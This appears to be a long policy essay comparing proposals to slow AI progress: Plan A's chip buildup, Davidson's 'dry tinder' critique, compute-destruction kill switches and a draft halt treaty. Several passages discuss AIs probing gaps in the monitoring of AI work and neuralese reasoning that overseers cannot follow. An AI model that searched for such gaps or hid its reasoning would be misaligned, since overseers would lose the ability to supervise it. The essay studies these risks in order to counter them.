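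### Do better methods need more compute?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 methods used in the first stage of training Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute in each method's published experiments. A quarter of the methods needed almost no compute. They do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. According to the paper, US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

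These figures exclude failed experiments and methods companies have kept secret. Each method also counts only once, however much it improves a model.

Josephson distinguishes methods that help at any scale from those that help little, or even do harm, until a model is large. Josephson's team tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 about a ninth of the full size. Three that help at any scale together gave the same benefit as 3.5 times more compute. Methods that depend on scale have brought gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical improvement to them. On this view, export controls do slow progress, because they make the most valuable methods harder to find and test. The evidence is thin, however, because the team tested only one small model, and nearly all of the scale-dependent gains it found came from the transformer, the 2017 design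 behind today's language models, and its descendants.

The transformer is also the clearest conflict between the two studies. In the catalogue, it appears to need little compute, since its inventors' published experiments used about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could now perform in a day and a half. In Josephson's account, it is the best example of a method that needs scale. Both can be right, because inventing a method may take little compute even if finding out how useful it is takes a lot. A very low cap on training would therefore leave some powerful methods known but undervalued, and developers might discover their value only after the cap ended. A cap near today's largest runs would hide much less of that value.

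Josephson also discusses an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Researchers might be using small experiments to predict what will work in large ones. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. The larger Chinese companies can get that many, so it is doubtful that the controls have kept them from testing new ideas.

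*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* ties methods to compute much more tightly. If *A* is the quality of methods and *E* is the compute spent on experiments, it assumes:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Here λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so progress keeps slowing if experimental compute stops growing. An appendix adds researchers to the equation and gives them about two-thirds of the weight. With the appendix's figures, if experimental compute froze while research staff kept growing by 60 percent a year, methods would eventually improve only about 1.35-fold a year, compared with about 3.5-fold recently. The paper assumes this equation without testing it.

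The Chinese lag allows a rough check. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.AI and MiniMax combined. Suppose that a Chinese company always has a tenth of the leader's compute, and that both grow their compute fivefold a year. If progress depended on compute alone and the company had to find every method itself, it would trail the leader by about 17 months, the time compute takes to grow tenfold. If it could use all of the leader's methods immediately, the lag would shrink to just under ten months, which is still longer than the measured average of seven.

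Chinese developers have clearly not been working in isolation. Distillation or more efficient methods of their own could explain why they lag by less than ten months, but so could a compute gap of less than tenfold at the strongest companies.

The steady lag does not show which study is right, because it would also appear if compute drives progress. A developer that always has a tenth of its rival's compute would then stay a fixed number of months behind, and Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much. The theories' predictions would differ if Chinese compute stopped keeping pace, as it may under the November rule. If the lag then grew quickly, the catalogue's reassuring conclusion about rival countries would look wrong.

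Scarcity may also help developers. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, says that Chinese companies cut the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, by a factor of ten because they could not just buy more chips. Z.AI says that its new GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times larger. But Epoch AI observes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. It doubts that developers with less compute innovate faster overall, and concludes that they probably cannot fully make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage.

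The two sides may be describing different kinds of progress. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to reproduce known capabilities with less compute, and Chinese companies have done this well. The evidence that the shortage helps them develop new capabilities first is much weaker.

### How know-how spreads

AI developers usually copy each other's advances within months. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies had their own within months, and some used several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. A small academic team that knew only the outlines of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, built a similar system within seven months. It scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure, compared with 90.2 percent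 for AlphaFold 2.

Soviet designers took four years to copy the American plutonium bomb, but they had to produce materials and make parts, whereas an AI method is mostly mathematics and code. As with the bomb, the first success shows everyone else that the goal is reachable.

Copying still takes work. MiniMax and Z.AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could learn everything from published papers. Researchers take some of the missing knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with far less compute, but many others have left universities for richer companies, so Epoch AI doubts that staff moves favour developers with few chips. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in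 China.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters that training produces, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, study it, train it further or use its outputs to train other models, without repeating the original training run. DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot have all released the weights of strong models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

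A government can still force a company to withdraw a closed model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. A similar order could not remove the copies of an open-weight model on private machines around the world.

A halt could not erase those copies, the published papers or what researchers remember. If research continued, this knowledge would not fade as knowledge of how to make Fogbank did, because people would be using it every day. Followers could also keep copying while the leaders could not pull ahead, so a company half a year behind when the halt began might be almost level a year or two later.

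However, the companies would not have equal hardware. The United States has 74 percent of the world's compute, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. By the end of a long halt, developers in several countries could probably train the strongest permitted model, but most developers with enough chips to go far beyond it would be American.

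## Plan A: holding back software while the stock of chips grows

Under Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 10,000-fold in ten years while governments held back the software that runs on them. Export controls do roughly the opposite, limiting Chinese developers' chips while their methods keep improving.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group recommends this future but does not predict it. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, in 2030 without the agreement, which delays it to 2040.

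### What the two governments would agree

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. They would trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, and expect to find about 98.5 percent. All of these chips would go into declared data centres that both sides could audit.

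Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal publication, that there would be two kinds of data centre. Those serving customers would stay private, but slow links between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Those used for research and training would publish their methods and code, but not the finished models' weights.

Both countries would keep to the same limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AIs were about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs, closely guarded and monitored, would then work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Around 2040, if people had come to trust the results, aligned AIs would take over a few ultimate safeguards, such as control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would follow.

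Until then, capability under Plan A is meant to rise mostly because developers have more chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, gives two main reasons. The first is that algorithms leak to secret projects, whereas governments can monitor and guard chips. The second is that developers with plenty of chips can spare the extra compute that safer methods require, known as a "safety tax". For example, a model that reasons in readable text may need more compute for the same work than one that reasons in internal numbers, which researchers call neuralese. But it is easier to supervise, because people cannot follow reasoning in neuralese.

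Software progress would slow under the plan but not stop. The co-author's estimates assume that algorithms and data would still provide half of the gains in capability. Companies would have less reason to invent new methods if they had to publish them for rivals to copy, and regulators would ban the dangerous ones. One critic in the AI Futures Project's online discussion doubted that regulators could cut the pace of algorithmic progress by more than half, because many small improvements would slip through while agencies argued about them. The critic was more confident that governments could control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

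### Why the plan does not wait longer

Alexander's main reason for stopping at about a decade is that agreements fail. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an AI slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading in its first ten years. At the same yearly risk, it would have a one in four chance of lasting twenty years intact.

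The chips that inspectors miss also limit Plan A. Alexander reports that the group calculated that a government hiding 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need a little over a decade to reach its own intelligence explosion. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal at about 20 percent.

Training also gets cheaper every year. If a university's computers could one day train a dangerous model, no inspection system could find every violator. Plan A probably brings that day closer, because a booming chip industry has a strong incentive to keep improving its products.

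Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might help them avoid, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander thinks these dangers alone would still allow a delay of decades. The risk of collapse matters more, and is also why the authors prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown.

### The speed of an intelligence explosion after a collapse

If the agreement has an even chance of failing, the consequences of failure deserve as much attention as the benefits of success. Tom Davidson examined those consequences in July in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay for the research group Forethought. The "dry tinder" is the stock of chips that builds up under the agreement and would feed an intelligence explosion if the agreement collapsed.

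By Plan A's figures, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 until early 2034, then about 1.6-fold a year. It increases roughly 100-fold by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson combines these figures with an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases would make it 5² = 25 times faster, and four would make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600.

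Kokotajlo later gave Lawfare a lower guess, that each tenfold increase in compute would triple the speed. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's chips.

| Year of collapse | Compute (2030 = 1) | Duration if each tenfold increase gives 5× speed | Duration if each tenfold increase gives 3× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 6 weeks |
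| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 4 to 5 days |

Neither guess comes from an experiment, but the difference between them matters because governments can do things in six weeks that they cannot do in two.

The growth in compute is also uncertain. If compute grows 16-fold in three years, as recent chip sales suggest, an explosion in 2033 would be about seven times faster on the higher estimate or four times faster on the lower one. The scenario's faster growth depends partly on AI and robots helping to build power plants and chip factories. When a reader questioned this, the AI Futures Project replied that shortages of energy and equipment would slow the growth but not prevent it.

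The table also leaves out the algorithms. Under Plan A, companies could research new methods but would have to publish them, and a consortium of governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. By the late 2030s there could be a long public list of methods that researchers expected to work but nobody was allowed to use. A government that left the agreement could start using them almost at once, on chips it already had. Its rivals would know the same methods, but at these speeds a head start of a few days might be enough.

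Meanwhile, more countries would become capable of an explosion. This is partly deliberate, because Plan A is meant to keep power over AI from concentrating in one place. According to Davidson, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent and everyone else's from 12 to 45 percent. Each additional project might cheat, and the others would have to worry about that. A government that expected a rival to start an explosion would be tempted to start its own first, as in Schelling's race to rearm.

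The harm from the added speed depends on how dangerous the alternative was. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast explosion, and the risk was only 10 percent, Plan A could create a new danger.

The co-author accepts that stored compute could easily leave the world at greater risk than if nobody had slowed down. But the years before a collapse would allow time for alignment work. A fast explosion would be less dangerous if AIs had already solved most of the alignment problem, which is much more plausible in 2039 than in 2033. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if a well-run version of the plan lasts ten years, 50 percent for a crude slowdown enforced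 by compute caps, and 20 percent for no slowdown. These are the co-author's personal guesses, and the 95 percent does not account for the chance that the plan fails early.

### What more chips can and cannot speed up

Some research takes time however many chips are available. One reader of Davidson's essay gave the example of an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. With more chips, researchers could run a thousand versions at once, but they would still have to wait a week for the results. Training has a similar limit, because it adjusts a model's parameters in a long sequence of steps, each of which depends on the last.

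Suppose 5 percent of a year-long explosion, about 18 days, is waiting that more chips can't shorten. On the fivefold estimate, everything else would take 14 days in 2033 and about half a day in 2040, so the whole explosion would last 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. The waiting therefore greatly lengthens Davidson's most extreme figure, an explosion within a day, but only roughly doubles the two weeks for 2033. AI researchers might also find ways to avoid much of the waiting, for instance by learning more from short experiments.

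A different objection is that research would run short of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier Forethought paper by Davidson, examines this with a formula that economists use for production:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is the research labour that AIs supply. Davidson sets α, which weights the two inputs, at one half. ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, research needs both, and even an unlimited supply of AI researchers cannot raise the pace above α^(1/ρ) × *K*.

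With compute fixed at 1, a ρ of −0.4, which economists have estimated for American manufacturing, limits progress to about six times the starting pace. A ρ of −0.2 raises the limit to 32 times, and −0.1 raises it to about 1,000 times. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so the compute shortage would matter only late in an explosion. The economic studies covered cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour many thousands of times. The studies also didn't cover workers who became steadily smarter. And as algorithms improve, researchers can run more experiments on the same chips.

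These are reasonable grounds for distrusting the manufacturing figures, but they do not establish a better estimate. The paper gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Forethought's companion piece, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also assumes constant compute. It estimates about a 60 percent chance of fitting three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in ten or more.

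Compute would grow under Plan A. The ceiling in the formula is proportional to *K*, so 100 times as many chips would make it 100 times higher. With a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling would rise from six times the starting pace to nearly 600 times. The formula probably exaggerates this gain, because it assumes that doubling both chips and labour doubles progress, when in reality many researchers working in parallel would repeat one another's work. But a shortage of compute is a poor reason to worry less about Plan A, because the more compute limits research, the more useful the stored chips would be to a government that broke the agreement.

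### Destroying the chips

Davidson had raised this problem while commenting on a draft. The authors' answer is what they call "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapses, the two governments destroy the data centres built under it and return to roughly the compute they had before. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, lists this ability to reverse progress as one of the plan's four principles. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), treats it as part of the authors' answer to Davidson.

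Each new data centre would have a kill switch that the rival country could operate, and its chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted permission. As a cruder backup, each country would build its new data centres where it could not hold them in a war. The United States would build in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build in Canada.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the owner would then wreck its data centres to keep the enemy from capturing them, so no missile strike would be needed. If the data centres were farther from the rival, the two sides would be more likely to fight over them, or to leave them standing because an attack wouldn't be worth it. Each country would also keep a smaller reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to its share before the deal.

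Kokotajlo calls the arrangement a fail-safe and says Plan A could go ahead without it, but at greater risk. Frightened governments might otherwise attack each other's data centres with missiles and start a world war.

If the destruction worked, it would remove the extra speed shown in the table. But people would still know the published algorithms, and copies of the strongest models might survive. The race that followed would begin with roughly the chips of 2030 and the methods of whatever year the deal had reached.

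Davidson doubts that the warning would come in time. On the fivefold estimate, an explosion in 2033 would take about two weeks, and monitors might need several days of that to confirm a violation. By 2040, the explosion could be over before they had confirmed it. A cheating government might also move its models and methods to safety before it lost its data centres, which would help it win the race to rebuild. Millions of expert-level AIs could be looking for gaps in the monitoring. Davidson wants AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but admits that people strengthening the monitoring would need to study the same gaps.

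Governments might also disagree about whether a violation had occurred. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, and that each side knows the other can see it. But experts would have to judge whether AI research had taken a dangerous turn, and they often disagree.

The plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes between American and Chinese regulators. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they reach a deal. One of the plan's authors replied to 1a3orn that even this would improve on the current situation, and offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one.

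The destruction would also have to be quick. Davidson worries that a government might disable the switches before it cheated, or send troops to defend its data centres. Keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres would help. But the arrangement works less well with three powers than with two. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy some of Europe's compute, and China might have made a deal with Europe.

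### Why retaliation protects the cheat

Davidson's greatest worry is that a government able to destroy its rival's data centres would decide not to. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. Under Plan A, if the United States broke the agreement, China would be supposed to destroy American data centres, knowing that the United States would then destroy Chinese ones. The same fear of retaliation would discourage China from enforcing the deal.

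Carrying out the threat would do enormous damage to China. Destroying data centres would achieve little if factories could quickly replace them, so the plan also puts each country's chip factories and robot industry within the other's reach. Davidson estimates that carrying out the threat would destroy the vast majority of the physical economy. It would also weaken China relative to the United States, from having more than half as much compute in 2040 to having only a tenth as much once both countries had to rely on their cold storage.

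Suppose China's leaders thought that losing most of their economy would be a fifth as bad as losing everything, whether to the United States or to an AI that nobody controlled. They would destroy the data centres only if they expected this to reduce the chance of losing everything by more than 20 percentage points. If the Americans had already copied their new models to a safe place, the reduction might well be smaller than that.

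Nuclear retaliation also has a credibility problem, since a country that has already been devastated gains little by devastating another. But nuclear peace holds as long as neither side fires, whereas under Plan A, a side that has cheated wins if the other does nothing. The agreement therefore depends on both governments staying convinced, through changes of president and years of lobbying by chip companies, that a fast intelligence explosion is too dangerous to allow.

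Kokotajlo suggests that fear would make governments act, and that they might attack each other's data centres even without an agreement. This is plausible for a government that thinks it is about to fall under a rival's control, but less so for one that is unsure what its rival is doing. Placing the data centres near the rival does not fully solve the problem either, because the owner would destroy them only if it expected to lose them, so someone would first have to decide to seize them.

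Davidson proposes that, as the danger grows, highly reliable AI systems should detect violations and destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat much more credible, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy. Governments would also have to define a violation precisely enough for a machine to recognise it, and the plan does not yet include a way for them to settle ordinary disagreements.

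Even a government willing to use the switches might not use them as intended. As 1a3orn points out, a country whose economy depended less on chips could use them to cripple its rival, and an unstable leader might use them for no good reason. Officials who foresaw this might never sign the agreement.

### Freezing the chips instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new AI chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. If that agreement collapsed, the world would have no more chips than when it began, so the table's multipliers would not apply.

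Plan A expects the stock of chips to grow 10,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Better methods have recently provided a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, so software could also add a lot of progress. If methods depend heavily on experimental compute, which is contested, a freeze might cut that gain to about 1.35-fold a year, or 20-fold in a decade, unless AI researchers made up the difference. Such a slowdown would suit an agreement meant to buy time.

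The main drawback of a chip freeze is that developers would have less compute for safety. They might have to use small models that reason in neuralese, whereas under Plan A they could use large ones that reason in readable text. Davidson considers this a serious problem, but argues that people will have to learn to align neuralese models eventually. Under a chip freeze, they could start with weaker AIs that are easy to align, then use those AIs to help develop neuralese models.

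Software is also harder to keep from secret projects. The co-author estimates that if all research were published, these projects could use 38 percent of all progress under Plan A, where half of progress comes from algorithms and data. If all progress came from software, the same assumptions imply that they could use about two-thirds of it. Strict secrecy would reduce the 38 percent to about 14 percent, but it would stop outsiders from checking how companies train their models. Davidson would favour methods that work only at large scale, and would design software to run well only on special chips.

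A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter thought a software-led plan would be meaningfully worse, because software progress is much less predictable. Somebody might discover a method that learns from far less data, and capabilities would jump without any new chips. The reader also thought governments would find it harder to agree on which research to allow than on how many chips to build.

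Davidson is not certain which approach is safer, but would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments that later needed more chips could build them, though this would take time. If they built chips first and then discovered that mutual destruction would not work, they would have to persuade people to give up very valuable data centres and factories.

The AI Futures Project still prefers progress through chips, provided governments can reverse that progress by destroying the chips. But its discussion of Plan A included a proposal close to Davidson's, with heavy limits on the chip supply and slower algorithmic progress. The person who proposed it thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and a reply ranked it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

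The co-author's own estimates give some support to freezing the chips. The co-author sees a 50 percent chance that the deal collapses and a 20 percent chance that a secret project overtakes it. A freeze would make a collapse much less dangerous, but it would also help secret projects, perhaps enough to narrow the gap between the two risks. Building the chips first looks better only if both governments could be counted on to destroy them.

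## A draft treaty that would halt chips and research as well

Plan A lets chips accumulate while governments hold back software, and Davidson's alternative does the opposite. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, would restrict both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments postpone superintelligence until they know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would form the treaty's first Executive Council, and a technical body would handle the detailed rules. People could keep using existing AI models.

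### What the treaty would limit

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and may use only methods on an approved list. Developers may train existing models further, but only up to 10^23 operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the 10^24 limit, and Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could complete the biggest permitted run in under 40 minutes.

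The treaty would create a hardware overhang on its first day, since developers could do training runs about 4,000 times larger than the limit. An early collapse would mostly return developers to their pre-treaty position rather than cause a 4,000-fold jump, because they would still have the much larger models they had trained before the treaty.

Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a declared, monitored site within 120 days. They could still own the chips and use them remotely. Inspectors could slow the links between chips to prevent training, as under Plan A. The chips would all still exist, but they would be harder to use in secret and easier to disable. The deadline looks optimistic, since an appendix to the draft allows two years to register the smallest clusters, though 16 H100s would also need about two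 years to reach the training limit.

Chip production would continue by default. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop only where they could not. The Executive Council could also cap annual output, so that countries could replace old chips without stockpiling new ones for a breakout. But the Council acts by consensus, so if either government refused a cap, the hardware overhang could keep growing.

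The treaty would also restrict work on making general AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training across unmonitored sites, and designing or making better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Researchers could still develop AI for specific uses, such as medical diagnosis. If everyone complied, the algorithmic overhang would stop growing, and new chips would add to the stock without giving more computing power per dollar each year.

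The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. The body would test models trained under the limits to see whether better methods were in use despite the restrictions. If so, it could lower the training thresholds, though unused methods would then accumulate, as they would under any cap that tightens.

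### How long chips last

If governments went beyond the draft and stopped all production of AI chips, the stock would shrink only as fast as chips failed. The most widely used failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. Faults in the processors and their memory caused 220 of these. TrendForce reports that this is equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips failing each year.

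Staff can often restart or repair hardware after an interruption, so not every interruption means a lost chip. IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the faults need the vendor's help, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Without any repairs, a cluster failing at those rates would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware in a year. A long production halt would make repairs harder as spare parts ran out.

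The longest detailed record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed its 18,688 graphics processors, which ran for nearly seven years and needed three rounds of rework. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that 60 to just over 90 percent of processors in the best-cooled part of the machine survived six years, depending on their position. That is a loss of roughly 2 to 8 percent a year. Newer chips may do worse, since H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, according to a finding cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

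Some estimates are much shorter. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years, partly based on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traces a similar claim to an anonymous interview, probably a paid one. Goedecke also points out that Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began selling in 2020.

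Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how long chips can work with how long owners keep them. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited electricity may replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same power. Epoch AI's estimate of a typical life of three to six years probably reflects some of this early retirement. If nobody could buy better chips, owners would have strong reason to keep the old ones running.

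### The stock after ten years

Suppose the halt begins with a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, the rough estimate for the end of 2026, and 9 percent of the stock fails permanently each year. The world had about 15 million in January 2026, so production in 2026 would be about 25 million. The table gives the stock in millions of H100-equivalents.

| New chips each year | At the start | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
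|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 25 | 16 |
| 2.5 million (a tenth of 2026 production) | 40 | 37 | 35 | 33 |
| 3.6 million (enough to replace losses) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 million (2026 production) | 40 | 99 | 129 | 185 |

Even a 90 percent cut in production would barely shrink the stock of chips in a decade. If production stopped entirely, half of the chips would fail about every seven years, which is faster than tritium decays. But the 16 million left after a decade would still be ten times the 1.5 million needed for the largest training run that developers could afford before the halt. The stock would stay above 1.5 million for about 35 years after production stopped.

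If 2 percent of the chips were lost each year, 33 million would be left after ten years. The true figure could also be lower than 16 million, since chips may fail more often as they age. There is little evidence beyond the eight-year-old Google chips that Goedecke mentions. Chips that the treaty kept switched off would probably last longer than chips in constant use.

Stopping production therefore keeps the stock of chips from growing but does not disarm anyone for decades. To disarm countries sooner, governments would have to destroy chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires. They rejected this option because they think inspectors can prevent misuse and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

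A ban on AI chips alone would also leave much of the ability to make them intact. AI chips and phone chips share some manufacturing processes, so factory staff would stay in practice, unlike the plutonium workers at Rocky Flats. One reader of Plan A suggested destroying the most advanced factories and their lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and breaking up the teams that build them. Someone pointed out in reply that this would make a secret project with 100,000 chips more dangerous, because nobody else would have anything stronger.

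### Methods, people, models and home computers

The draft would make it illegal to teach or share banned research. This might slow its spread, but it could not remove the papers and code that researchers had already published.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Another 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic skills. If the researchers changed careers, their practical skills would fade, as weapons designers' skills did, but only over many years. The draft's supporters could pay researchers to do other work, as Western governments did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

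Released models are harder to deal with. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the training limit, many with public weights. The treaty bans large amounts of further training but cannot stop people from finding better ways to prompt a model or letting it work longer on a problem.

This problem has grown since the treaty was drafted in August 2025. The draft assumed that running existing models would not do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors mainly had to watch for training. It warned that models able to automate much of AI research would require much more intrusive checks on what people used them for. Now that AI is speeding up its own development, a treaty would probably need some of those checks from the start. Otherwise, a company could use permitted models on registered chips to do banned research.

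Under the draft treaty, people could keep small numbers of chips at home or at work, which would matter little at first. But the draft assumes that if methods keep improving at their historical rate, the compute needed for a given capability will fall threefold a year. After two and a half years at that rate, one H100 could do what 16 could do when the treaty began, and eventually ordinary consumer computers could become dangerous.

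### Why research is harder to police than chips

Inspectors looking for a large data centre can search for its power lines, heat and sales records. Scher and colleagues think finding 100,000 chips is easy and finding 10,000 is probably easy too, but finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A few researchers testing a new approach to AI might need only common computers, and their work would look much like permitted research.

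To detect such work, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistle-blowers. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs, since a new method would suggest that somebody had broken the ban. These measures might expose a large programme but could easily miss a small one. If governments suspected a secret site, they could ask for an inspection within 24 hours. However, the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the draft's wording would allow the United States or China to block an inspection of its own site.

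A research ban is also harder to justify than a limit on chips, because it restricts what people may study, publish and teach rather than expensive machines that few people own. In the United States, it might violate the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. General and specific research are also hard to separate, since a method that lets a medical model learn from fewer scans might help a general model too.

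Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban on it, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers or let the treaty fail. They think such monitoring would be wrong and may be impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

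This argument depends on how much research can proceed without large training runs. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review of Plan A thinks sudden improvements that need far less compute than the leading models use have been rare. If Josephson is also right that most valuable methods depend on scale, the training limit would slow research by itself, and a ban would add less. That is a good reason to skip a research ban during a pause of a year or two, but over several decades even a rare breakthrough becomes fairly likely.

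### The risk that a long halt fails

A halt is more likely to fail the longer it lasts. Eli Lifland, a co-author of Plan A, estimates a risk of roughly 35 to 40 percent that an international slowdown or pause will end or become much less effective within five years, with the two outcomes about equally likely. Plan A's authors put its ten-year risk at about 48 percent, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

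If these guesses are right, an agreement that survived its first five years would have about a one in six chance of failing in the next five. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty might not last as long as it needs to, but they do not give a probability.

Lifland tentatively expects that a complete halt would be more likely to fail than Plan A, because better AI could help governments develop technology to keep the agreement stable. If Plan A collapsed after three years, researchers would also have had stronger models to help with alignment research, whereas a complete halt would have given them time but little extra help. Critics of Plan A reply that a simple rule against training new models is easier to agree on than repeated judgments about which models are safe. They also doubt that AI close to dangerous capabilities would make governments trust each other more.

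If the agreement failed, developers could make a much smaller sudden advance after a complete halt than after a partial one, which is the best reply to the risk of failure. The table estimates how far a developer could advance beyond the best pre-halt model if the agreement failed after five years. It assumes that the developer uses the same share of the world's chips as before and that no one uses better methods until the agreement ends.

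| What happened during the five years | Gain in effective compute | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips, no better methods | 0.6-fold | None |
| No new chips, methods improve 1.35-fold a year | 2.8-fold | 4 months |
| 2026 chip production, no better methods | 3.2-fold | 5 months |
| 2026 chip production, methods improve 1.35-fold a year | 14-fold | 11 months |
| Chips and methods both continue on their recent trends | 51,000-fold | Almost 4 years |

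Even an imperfectly enforced full halt would leave less than a year of stored progress, while a pause that held capabilities constant but let chips and research continue would leave almost four years. These figures extrapolate a trend well beyond its data, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were far off.

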